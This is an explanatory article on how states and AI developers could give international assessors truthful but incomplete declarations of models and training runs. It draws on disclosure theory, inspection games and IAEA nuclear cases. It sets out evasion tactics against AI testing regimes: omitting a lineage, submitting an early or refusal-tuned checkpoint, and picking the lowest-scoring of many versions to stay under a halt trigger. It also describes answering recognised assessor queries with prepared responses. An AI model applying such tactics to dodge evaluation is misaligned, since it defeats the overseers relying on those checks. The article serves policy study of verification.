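# Selective declaration of AI models and training runs to international assessors

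## What is declared, what is examined and how the two can differ

Selective declaration is the practice of giving an inspector a truthful but partial account. In AI governance, the term concerns proposals for international agreements that rest on self-reporting. A state or company would submit a declaration, which is a formal list of its AI models, the computing work that produced them and the sites where that work took place. An outside assessor would then check the list and test the systems on it. An agreement could also require training to stop if the tests show that a system has a dangerous ability. A developer that expects to fail such a test has a reason to be selective about which systems the assessor sees.

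No agreement of this kind is in force as of December 2026. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have faced the same problem for decades because they also work from declarations, and researchers who write about AI agreements borrow from them.

### Runs, checkpoints and triggers

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model does its job well. A training run is one continuous use of computing power to produce or improve a model. Runs at the leading edge of the field are industrial in scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, defines large-scale development as work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months.

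During a run, engineers save copies of the weights, partly so that they don't lose months of work if hardware fails. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model, so a four-month run produces a series of models, most of them weaker than the final one.

Developers usually train the finished base model further on a smaller, chosen body of material so that it follows instructions, writes better code or refuses certain requests. This is called fine-tuning, and it can take a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original run. A base model and all the versions later trained from it form a model lineage. One lineage may contain dozens of versions with quite different abilities, and one version may help with a cyberattack when another refuses.

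A capability trigger is a measured ability that obliges the parties to halt or limit training once a system shows it. Baker and colleagues give a halt as one example of a rule that states might agree on. Parties would refrain from developing a model further, or deploying it widely, "while it would pose unmanageable security risks". They add that a breach would have visible results, since further training creates a new model with higher performance. An assessor can use this evidence only if they get to see the new model.

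The trigger for a halt depends on a measurement of one particular system, so the choice of system can decide whether a halt follows. Suppose the parties set the line at 50 per cent on an agreed test of hacking ability, and a developer has one checkpoint that scores 40 per cent and a later one that scores 60. If the assessor receives the earlier checkpoint, no halt follows, even though the test is sound and the score is genuine.

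### A truthful list with something missing

A declaration can be incorrect, because it states something false, or incomplete, because it omits something the rules require.

A hypothetical developer has three lineages: Alder, which runs a public chatbot; Birch, which writes software; and Cedar, an unreleased research system with the strongest abilities of the three. The developer declares only Alder and Birch. It gives their sizes, dates and training data accurately, and when the assessor tests them, both fall below the trigger. The declaration contains no false statements, so it is correct, but it is incomplete because it omits Cedar. The assessor can check correctness by comparing the declaration with the things it describes, but checking completeness requires evidence from outside the declaration, such as chip inventories, power use or staff testimony.

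Models and training runs can be sorted into four lists, each potentially shorter than the one before: those the developer has, those the rules require it to declare, those it does declare, and those the assessor tests. Cedar can drop out at the second, third or fourth list.

Omission means that the developer declares less than the rules require. It may leave out the Cedar lineage altogether, or declare the lineage but leave out one of its training runs. Either way, it has broken the agreement and is relying on nobody noticing.

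Version choice happens between the declaration and the test. The developer declares Cedar but submits an early checkpoint, or a version heavily fine-tuned to refuse dangerous requests, and keeps the stronger version for its own use. Whether this breaches the rule depends on its wording. A rule that calls for "a representative model" gives the developer considerable discretion over what to submit. Requiring the most capable version allows less, but the assessor then has to know which version that is.

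Exemption happens before anyone writes a declaration. A government designates Cedar as a military project, or moves it to a classified site, and relies on a scope exclusion, a rule that places a class of activity outside inspection. The declaration can then be correct and complete even though it omits the most capable system in the country. A size threshold can have the same effect without any secrecy, because a developer does not have to declare a run that stays just under the limit.

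Selective declaration differs from falsifying a test result. In a falsified test, the assessor examines the right system but gets a wrong result because somebody altered the score or obtained the questions in advance. Baker and colleagues mention a subtler version, in which a dishonest developer recognises the assessor's queries from their wording or network address and returns specially prepared answers. To guard against falsification, an assessor can repeat the test with new questions under tighter control. Repeating tests doesn't help with selective declaration. Alder and Birch would get the same honest scores each time without revealing Cedar, an early checkpoint would still perform like an early checkpoint, and an exempt programme has no test to repeat. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat the two problems separately, writing that one could have a perfect set of tests and still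 "be unaware of hidden models that should be tested".

Gaps can also be innocent. Companies lose records, and they buy other companies that kept poor ones. Definitions cause even more trouble. If a run crashes after two weeks and engineers restart it from a checkpoint with different data, it could count as one run or two. A small model trained to imitate a large one's answers may or may not belong to the large model's lineage. Two honest firms could decide these cases differently and submit declarations that do not match. Baker and colleagues concede that their term "large-scale" is imprecise and leave the exact threshold to policymakers.

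A company with no dangerous system to hide may still deliberately omit something from its declaration because it fears theft. A full declaration of how it uses its chips would contain its weights and algorithms, which are its most valuable property. An assessor who discovers an omission therefore still has to find out the reason for it. Baker and colleagues list responses of rising severity: ask for clarification, investigate a narrow question, apply more intrusive checks in one place, demand a temporary pause of the chips concerned, or impose partial penalties. Blame is also hard to assign when one company owns the chips, another rents them and a government hosts both. They suggest requiring the chip owner and the host government to report violations, so that failing to report counts against them.

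### Four tasks for an assessor

Baker and colleagues took as their starting point a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies states' compliance with nuclear non-proliferation rules, and reworked it for AI. In their scheme organisations declare which large collections of AI chips they own and what they used them for. Since the account of use is so sensitive, it would pass through technology that lets an assessor run agreed checks without reading the secrets. The checking comes down to four tasks, with these labels:

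- 1.A: verify that the declaration describes each declared use accurately, meaning that the developer really did the training it reports and that this training produced the declared model.
- 1.B: assuming accurate descriptions, verify that the declared models, data and code have the required properties, for instance that a model's dangerous abilities stay below a trigger.
- 2.A: verify that known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what the declaration covers.
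- 2.B: verify that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered stock of chips, that could do such work.

The reasoning is that if all declared uses comply with the rules, and there are no undeclared uses, then all uses comply. The earlier *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) instead covers ten methods for detecting two types of violation, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. Neither type clearly covers a developer whose training and data centres are authorised but who submits the wrong version of a model for testing. Baker and colleagues treat linking a declared run to the model it produced as a separate task. They also propose six layers of technical and human checks for the four tasks, though many of the technologies do not exist yet.

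The second pair of tasks is meant to detect omissions. If the developer trained Cedar in a declared data centre, task 2.A should reveal it, because the declared work will be less than the chips could have done. Suppose the centre holds 20,000 chips and the declaration covers 100 days, for a total of two million chip-days. If Alder and Birch account for 1.3 million of them, the developer must explain the other 700,000. If it trained Cedar somewhere the assessor doesn't know about, the known centre's accounts will balance and only task 2.B can help.

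Version choice is harder to classify. A developer that presents an early checkpoint as the finished model has made a false statement about how the model was produced, which task 1.A is meant to catch. If the developer labels the checkpoint honestly, the remedy is task 1.B, provided that the rules let the assessor test every declared version and not only the one offered. A stronger version that the developer produced by brief fine-tuning and never declared is difficult to cover. In principle, the fine-tuning is undeclared computing and belongs under task 2.A, but Baker and colleagues designed their framework for thousands of chips running over multiple months, and they say that it does not necessarily reach small-scale work. They think only two of their six layers (security features inside the chips, and devices that read the traffic between chips) might do so.

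None of the four tasks covers the exemption route. All four take the rules as given and check whether a party has kept them, and a programme that the rules exempt keeps them automatically. The omission is deliberate, as Baker and colleagues say that they study compliance with rules and leave the writing of good rules to others. Their table of possible rules includes limits on military models, so the framework could extend to military work if negotiators agreed to include it. If they do not, even perfect performance on all four tasks would not show what an exempt programme can do. At most, an assessor might learn the rough size of exempt work that shares a declared data centre, because the accounts would show how much computing it used.

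Strong detection in one task hardly compensates for weak detection in another. Baker and colleagues argue that the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest task, since a cheat who knows the odds will target that one. If four tasks had hypothetical detection rates of 90, 90, 80 and 30 per cent, the regime would catch about 30 per cent of rational cheats, not the average of 72.5 per cent. They add two qualifications. The easiest violation to hide may also be the most expensive to carry out, as a secret data centre surely is. A cheat may also spread small violations over several tasks, such as a little unreported work in a known centre and a little in a hidden one, so that each stays under the threshold. To guard against this, they propose a margin of safety, for example setting the threshold within each task at half the overall one.

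### Arrangements in December 2026

No international assessor can require anyone to declare AI models or training runs. In June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* proposed a system in which developers would notify their host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would check for the notification before granting access. This would make omission difficult for developers that rent their chips, but less so for those that own them. The board also observed that laws and initiatives in the European Union, the United States and China already contain self-reporting requirements, but that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

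The closest thing to an intergovernmental arrangement between the two leading AI powers is a dialogue, whose history Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces. American and Chinese officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026 led to a new dialogue, which both governments confirmed during Xi's visit to the United States that September. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a communication channel for incidents. (SI, for "super intelligence",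 is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two items from the Chinese side. Neither text mentions declarations or inspection.

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, without committing to slow development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Such an exchange lets them compare methods but gives neither side access to the other's models. As of 17 November, that month's talks had not yet taken place, and public statements did not cover who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). On 20 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed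 at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Research on verification has moved somewhat faster than diplomacy. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how the United States and China could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each could check. It describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

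Testing of models remains national and, in the United States, voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has arrangements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. Asia Society says CAISI has the US government's largest pool of expertise in such evaluations, but neither licenses models nor controls their release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Asia Society also says that China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier models. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access to a company's work, have that access only if the developer invites them. A purely voluntary arrangement does not oblige a company to show every model it has, so a company that withholds a model like Cedar may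 have broken no rule.

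## What models of disclosure and inspection predict

A developer that is free to withhold a model will not always want to. Around 1980, economists identified conditions under which a party that can stay silent discloses everything, because others would otherwise assume something worse than the truth. If AI developers met these conditions, an assessor would have little need to search for missing models. Developers mostly don't meet them, and the conditions that fail are the ones that matter for whether a developer omits a model and which version it declares.

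### The unravelling argument

Suppose five developers have one model each, and the models score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a test of dangerous ability. The assessor knows these five scores but not which developer has which. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie about it. The more dangerous the assessor believes a model to be, the more heavily it restricts the developer, so every developer wants its model to look harmless.

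Suppose that all five start by staying silent. The assessor has to treat them alike, as if each had scored the average of 50. The developers at 10 and 30 can do better by proving their scores, so they do. The remaining three average 70, which gives the developer at 50 a reason to disclose its score. That leaves 70 and 90, with an average of 80, so the developer at 70 discloses too. Only the developer at 90 is still silent, so the assessor can work out its score. Economists call this process unravelling. If the assessor assumes the worst of every silent developer from the outset, the same result follows in one step.

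Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and a buyer who decides how much to order. The salesman can be as vague as he likes but cannot lie. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the buyer suspects that anything withheld is unfavourable, and the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument at about the same time.

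In the proof, the salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he does instead must leave the buyer with an opinion of the product at least as high as the full facts would. But a buyer who interprets reports correctly cannot overestimate products on average, so the buyer's opinion must match the facts every time.

### Where unravelling stops

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom acknowledged that this takes verification to an extreme. He suggested, but did not pursue, a variant in which the number of pieces of data is random and the buyer cannot verify it. The main difficulty for an AI agreement is checking completeness, which the theorem assumes the buyer can already do. An assessor who could do that would know about Cedar, the unlisted lineage in the earlier example.

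*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) seeks to explain why managers withhold information that would move their firm's share price without affecting its future earnings. Dye argued that shareholders cannot always tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, so managers with bad news can pass for managers with no news.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much an AI developer could hide in this way. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer has an unlisted lineage. If the lineage exists, its danger score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. If it doesn't, the danger is zero. Let t be the average danger that the assessor attributes to a silent developer. A developer with an unlisted lineage will reveal it if its score is below t and hide it if the score is above t. The assessor expects this, so t must equal the actual average danger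 among developers who stay silent. If q is the probability that the lineage exists (here 0.5) and t is expressed as a fraction of 100, then t satisfies qt² − 2t + q = 0.

If the assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lineage exists (q = 0.5), the cut-off is about 0.27. Developers therefore reveal lineages that score below 27 and hide the other 73 per cent, including every one that an assessor would want to halt. The cut-off rises to 63 if the assessor is 90 per cent sure that a lineage exists, and to 87 at 99 per cent. Developers disclose every lineage only if the assessor is certain that there is one to disclose. Although the assessor in this example makes no mistakes in reasoning, a little doubt is enough to let developers hide the most dangerous systems.

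Disclosure can also harm the developer. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, everybody knows that the manager has information, but releasing it is expensive. If proving a score exposes design secrets, and each of the five developers considers that as bad as 25 points of suspicion, the developers at 10 and 30 still come forward. The developer at 50 could lower the assessor's estimate from 70 to 50, but that gain of 20 is smaller than the harm of 25, so the developers at 50, 70 and 90 all stay silent. An assessor who assumes the worst will be wrong about two of the three. If the harm falls to 15 points, the developer at 50 discloses, and below 10 the developer at 70 does too. This is a good argument for checks that don't expose the secrets.

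Unravelling also requires suspicion to have consequences for whoever stays silent. Milgrom's buyer responds to silence by ordering less, which requires nobody's permission. An international assessor would have to persuade governments to halt a programme because somebody had said nothing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement mechanisms for AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify a response to violations. That is reasonable for a largely technical paper, but unravelling never starts without a response. Milgrom found an equilibrium without unravelling in his own model, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman sends only empty ones. He set it aside because a buyer would hardly ignore precise information that affected his own purchase, but a body that answers to the states it inspects might well ignore such information.

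Negotiators could write the consequence into the agreement, for instance by counting unexplained chip time as if it had gone into a model above the trigger. The developer with 700,000 unexplained chip-days would then have a strong reason to show what it did with them. This presumption works when the assessor can see that something needs explaining, so it would not help with a data centre that the assessor has never heard of.

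### The effect of choosing the version

A developer that declares a lineage can still choose which version to submit. Suppose the scores of a lineage's versions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 4, and training must halt if the assessor measures 55 or more. A version picked at random would score below 55 about 23 per cent of the time, since 55 is three quarters of a standard deviation below the mean.

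If the developer instead makes ten versions, tests them privately and submits the one with the lowest score, a halt follows only when all ten reach 55. If the scores are independent, the chance of that is 0.77 to the tenth power, or about 8 per cent. The submitted version therefore falls below the trigger about 92 per cent of the time, although the developer has falsified nothing and the lineage is as dangerous as before.

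Real checkpoints are not independent, because versions of one lineage share a base model and most of their training data. If one is good at hacking, the others probably are too. Choosing among them exploits only the differences between them. The table gives the chance that the lowest-scoring version falls below the trigger when the versions share none, half or nine tenths of their variance.

| Versions to choose from | Independent scores | Half the variance shared | Nine tenths shared |
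|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 40% | 35% | 28% |
| 5 | 72% | 53% | 35% |
| 10 | 92% | 66% | 39% |
| 20 | 99% | 76% | 43% |

When versions share nine tenths of the variance in their scores, having ten to choose from raises the developer's chances from 23 to 39 per cent, a useful but far from decisive gain. The table covers only random variation between versions. A developer can also submit an early checkpoint or a version trained to refuse dangerous requests. These score lower by design, so correlation between ordinary versions does not protect against them.

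An assessor who knows about the selection can correct for it. Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N observations. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer, who knows N, concludes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. In the independent example, an assessor who knew that the developer had picked the lowest of ten could lower the trigger from 55 to about 50, and the submitted version would again pass 23 per cent of the time. The correction does harm if the assessor guesses N wrongly. With a trigger of 50, an honest developer that made only one version would pass less than 3 per cent of the time.

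Selection can even make a sample more informative. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compared the highest results from a larger set with the same amount of randomly chosen data. Which is better for the decision-maker depends on the distribution's reverse hazard rate (the density at a given score divided by the chance of scoring no higher). Selection always helps under some distributions and always harms under others. It helps when the noise is normal, and because the normal distribution is symmetric, this is also true of selecting the lowest scores. The lowest score of ten independent versions has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, against 4 for a random one, so it is a more precise guide to the lineage's average once the assessor has allowed for the selection.

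The assessor's main problem is not knowing how many versions there were. A similar problem arises on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, where companies have tested several private versions and published the best. Requiring developers to log every version before testing it would tell assessors the number, if the log were complete.

### Sampling from a declared list

Even with an honest log, an assessor may lack the staff to test everything on it, and the usual solution is to test a random sample. Suppose a developer declares 40 training runs and misdescribes 4 of them, and the assessor picks 10 at random. The chance that all four false entries are among the 30 runs it doesn't examine is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or 30 per cent. The assessor therefore has about a 70 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry. If it examines 20 runs, that chance rises to 95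 per cent.

An assessor may pick a false entry and fail to recognise it. If each examination has a 70 per cent chance of exposing a false description, the chance of catching one with a sample of 10 drops to about 55 per cent. That is still a respectable chance for a quarter of the work, and the developer cannot reduce it by guessing which runs the assessor will choose.

An assessor who chooses from a developer's list of 40 runs has no chance of examining a forty-first that the developer never listed, even if the assessor examines all 40. A clean result may also lead people to believe that the declaration is complete, because careful descriptions of the declared runs make a declaration look better, whatever the developer has left out.

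To catch an omission, the assessor has to sample from something other than the developer's list. It could choose chips and dates at random and ask which declared run each chip was working on that date. In the earlier example, where 35 per cent of a data centre's chip-days had no explanation, ten such draws would include at least one unexplained chip-day about 99 per cent of the time. The assessor would need trustworthy records of what each chip did for this to work.

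### How much inspection deters

An assessor can deter violations without catching every one if the prospect of being caught is bad enough. Researchers study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party that could gain by breaking the rules. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious work on these games in the early 1960s, and Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir later wrote the standard survey.

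In the basic game a state gets nothing extra for complying. An undetected violation brings a gain G, and a detected one costs a penalty S. The assessor inspects with probability p, and an inspection uncovers a violation with probability b, so the overall chance of detection is pb. The expected value of cheating is

(1 − pb)G − pbS.

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which requires pb to be at least G/(G + S). The assessor must therefore inspect with probability

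p ≥ G / (b(G + S)).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition in terms of the chance of escaping detection. A state complies if that chance is below a threshold, which falls as the gain from violating grows relative to the sanction.

Suppose the gain from cheating is G = 1 and the penalty is S = 4. If an inspection catches 70 per cent of violations (b = 0.7), the assessor needs to inspect with a probability of about 0.29. A few good inspections backed by a serious penalty can therefore deter cheating that would often succeed. If b falls to 0.1, the formula gives an impossible inspection probability of 2, so even inspecting every time would not be enough unless the penalty rose to at least nine times the gain.

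More inspections improve detection only if they do not all miss the same violations. Three independent inspections, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, would catch a violation 27 per cent of the time, which is more than the 20 per cent the assessor needs when G = 1 and S = 4. But independence is a poor assumption when the violation is an omission. An assessor who visits only the declared data centres will miss a run in an undeclared one on every visit. For that kind of violation b is zero, so no penalty, however large, would deter it.

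Avenhaus illustrates the theory with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If passengers care only about money, the right share to check is the fare divided by the fine, and he reports that the city's figures came close to this. But a ticket inspector can find a fare dodger by checking passengers on the train, whereas an assessor may not know that an undeclared model exists.

Avenhaus shows that false alarms can rule out full compliance. If inspections sometimes accuse an innocent state, which harms both sides, and the inspector and the state choose their strategies at the same time, then in equilibrium the state cheats with some probability. In his model, the state complies if the inspector instead commits publicly to inspecting and announces in advance how sensitive its test will be, though both sides must still accept some false alarms. An AI assessor would surely face false alarms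 too, because crashed runs and missing logs have many innocent explanations.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a pause in frontier AI development between two rival countries. In its worked example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gains 0.7 (G) if it isn't discovered and loses 1.5 (S) if it is, because both countries then return to racing. The formula G/(G + S) gives the chance of detection needed to deter cheating as about 32 per cent, the same figure Gan reports.

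A country facing those odds has no reason to cheat, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. That may be hard to accept if a secret advance would have severe consequences. Gan measures monitoring by the rate at which it would find evidence of a secret advance. At the start of the pause, about 0.032 findings a month is enough to deter cheating, but cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10 per cent would take about six times that rate. In the example, neither country would pay for even twice the deterrent rate, because monitoring would then cost more than cooperation is worth.

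Gan's main result is that a secret programme catches up faster the later in a pause it starts, because compute keeps growing. The country that is behind would need 12 months to overtake its rival at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years in. Monitoring has to produce a finding within that time, and it costs more as the time gets shorter. In the example, which has a planned pause of 36 months, the required monitoring becomes too expensive after month 18.9. At half the cost, it would stay affordable through month 31.8, after which the scheduled restart would come before a secret programme could catch up. Even perfect proof of an omission may therefore be useless if it arrives a year later.

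### When access exposes secrets

Gan counts the money and staff that monitoring requires but not the information it reveals to a rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this exposure is the main reason states rarely agree to limit weapons. In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other wants assurance that it isn't. Monitoring makes arming easier to detect, but it may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict. Inspectors can recruit sources or identify targets, and a rival can infer more from even a voluntary report than it states.

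A deal has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, the chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to deter one. Under the security requirement, the monitoring must not reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. No agreement is possible if one state needs more monitoring to be assured of compliance than the other can safely allow.

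The transparency requirement comes from an inequality that is easy to work through with invented numbers. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period and τ the chance that monitoring detects it. The cheat loses the rewards of the deal if it succeeds, because Coe and Vaynman assume that new weapons become known at once, or if it fails and the monitoring detects the attempt. Leaving out the small discount on future payoffs, the state complies if

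(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × reward ≥ λ × gain − cost of the attempt.

With a reward of 1, a gain of 4 and a cost of 0.1, monitoring must detect an attempt with a probability of at least 0.22 if λ is 0.1, and at least 0.63 if λ is 0.2. If monitoring with a detection probability above 0.5 would expose too many secrets, a deal is possible for the slower programme anywhere between 0.22 and 0.5, but impossible for the faster one, although both states may be willing to comply.

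Coe and Vaynman's analysis explains why an honest state might withhold information. They cite Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002 US intelligence concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing. An assessor following the unravelling argument would have made the same mistake, because silence is evidence of guilt only when innocent states can disclose with little harm to themselves.

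The severity of the conflict between assurance and secrecy depends on what a treaty limits and where the work takes place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes a long time at a few large plants, but a state could make the weapons quickly at many military bases, so the second ban needs much more intrusive access. Large training runs resemble the production of fissile material in this respect, and brief fine-tuning resembles weaponisation. A commercial data centre with no military tenants should also be easier to open to inspectors than one where a defence ministry rents space. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if monitoring exposed nothing of military value, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Verification methods that protect secrets are therefore highly valuable.

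*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their argument to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Daley is less hopeful that technology will settle the matter, because better analysis of chip records would improve detection but also let a rival infer more from the same records. Governments would then have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. He recalls that both sides made this kind of political judgement in early 1963, during talks on banning nuclear tests, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven.

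### The state as a rational player

All these models treat a state as one calculating actor, which is a considerable simplification when private companies do most of the training. A ministry may not know about a company's unreleased model, so the uncertainty in Dye's model can exist inside a state as well as between the state and the assessor. A company may also gain from an omission while its government bears the penalty. Unless domestic law passes the penalty on to the company, G and S apply to different parties and their ratio predicts very little.

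To show that compliance is a stable choice, an inspection game has to work out what a state would get by violating an agreement. Officials sometimes object that this insults states by assuming they will cheat on agreements they have ratified, but Avenhaus rightly answers that it implies nothing about how often states cheat. A more serious objection is that nobody knows the payoffs. Gan concedes that no evidence guides the values he assigns to national survival and strategic control. In the basic game, raising the gain G from 1 to 10 while S stays at 4 lifts the required detection chance from 20 to 71 per cent, so an inspection that catches 70 per cent of violations no longer deters them. A government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive might well see the gain as that large. Daley similarly concludes that a leader that expects its advantage to last has little reason to join and accept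 monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman assume that successful arming becomes known at once, which fits a tested bomb better than a trained model. A state could keep a model on its own servers and use it for research or espionage without announcing it. If the state could benefit from the model in secret, it would lose the rewards of the deal only when monitoring exposed the model. The required chance of detection would then rise from 0.22 to 0.30 in the slower of the two examples and from 0.63 to 0.70 in the faster one.

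## Undeclared nuclear activities and how they were found

Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly visited sites that states had declared. That year, Iraq turned out to have a large undeclared enrichment programme. Governments then gave the agency better ways to look for omissions. Its later investigations show how well these work and how much the results depend on the state under investigation.

### How a state declares its nuclear material

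The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits every other party to forgo nuclear weapons. Each of these other parties signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are measures to account for nuclear material and monitor it. The agreement requires a government to declare its entire inventory of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities (Congressional Research Service, *Iran’s Nuclear Program*, 2026).

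The state starts with an initial report on all its nuclear material. It then supplies the design of each facility and reports later changes in stock, such as a delivery of fuel. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. From time to time the operator takes a full inventory, and the inspectors compare it with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

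Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg, so if inspectors find 512 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. Measurement error makes this method weaker at large plants. If a plant processes 8 tonnes a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

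This bookkeeping can show that someone has taken material out of the declared stock, but not that a state has material it never declared. The agreements always covered all nuclear material in a state, but routine inspectors went to agreed points inside declared facilities, partly because industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan had wanted to protect their nuclear companies from disruption and spying. The agreements also allowed "special inspections" at other places, but before 1991 the IAEA had never used one to look for a secret site.

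### Iraq

Iraq had been under safeguards since 1972. It declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and their fuel, some of which was highly enriched uranium. Inspectors checked the fuel about twice a year. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they found all of it in place.

Iraq had not declared its programme to enrich uranium, that is, to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 until the material can fuel a reactor or, at much higher levels, a bomb. Since about 1982 Iraqi scientists had been building calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that most experts considered obsolete. They did some of this work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit.

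Inspectors discovered the programme because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in the country, and defectors and US intelligence told them where to look. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with calutron parts. Iraq admitted to the programme on 7 July, about nine years after it began. On 18 July the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents the member states, found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement. Inspectors spent the following years destroying or removing what they found.

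They also learned that after invading Kuwait, Iraq had started a crash project to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and make one bomb. The fuel was still there in November 1990 because the project was behind schedule. Iraq had declared the fuel correctly throughout, but no one could tell from the declaration what Iraq intended to do with the fuel.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until April 1992. In its initial report that May, it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a weapon, and said it had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

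The inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory at Yongbyon where the separation had taken place and sent the residue for analysis. Plutonium from a reactor contains the isotope plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the decay acts as a clock that restarts with each batch. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

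2^(t/14.3) − 1.

In 1992, plutonium separated one, two or three years earlier would show ratios of about 5, 10 or 16 per cent respectively. A single operation should have left plutonium of one age, but the analysts found several ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different composition from the declared product, so the two could not have come from the same batch.

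The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, but not how much it had produced. Analysing the waste would have helped to determine the amount. US satellite photographs showed two places near the laboratory that appeared to hold waste, and workers seemed to have disguised one of them with soil and trees. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, less than eleven months after North Korea had submitted its initial report, the IAEA Board reported the country to the Security Council.

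In 1994 inspectors lost a second source of evidence, the fuel rods in the Yongbyon reactor. From the rods, they could have determined how long each had been there, and therefore whether North Korea had secretly replaced an earlier load. North Korea removed about 8,000 rods without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed, so nobody could reconstruct the reactor's history afterward. An agreement with the United States that October froze the known plants but postponed the question of past plutonium production. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

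The inspectors had therefore proved an omission within months, using measurements that North Korea could not refute, but they still did not get into the waste sites. The IAEA has not demanded a special inspection of a suspect site since. The only other case, in Romania in 1992, was an inspection that the Romanian government requested.

### South Africa

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and submitted its initial report that October. It had produced highly enriched uranium for over a decade, so the IAEA's members asked the agency to check that the report was complete, and in this case the state wanted the inspectors to succeed.

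The declaration listed the uranium but not what it had been used for. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh and dismantled them before signing the treaty. The rules required a list of current material but no account of former weapons, so the initial report could omit the bombs and still be complete.

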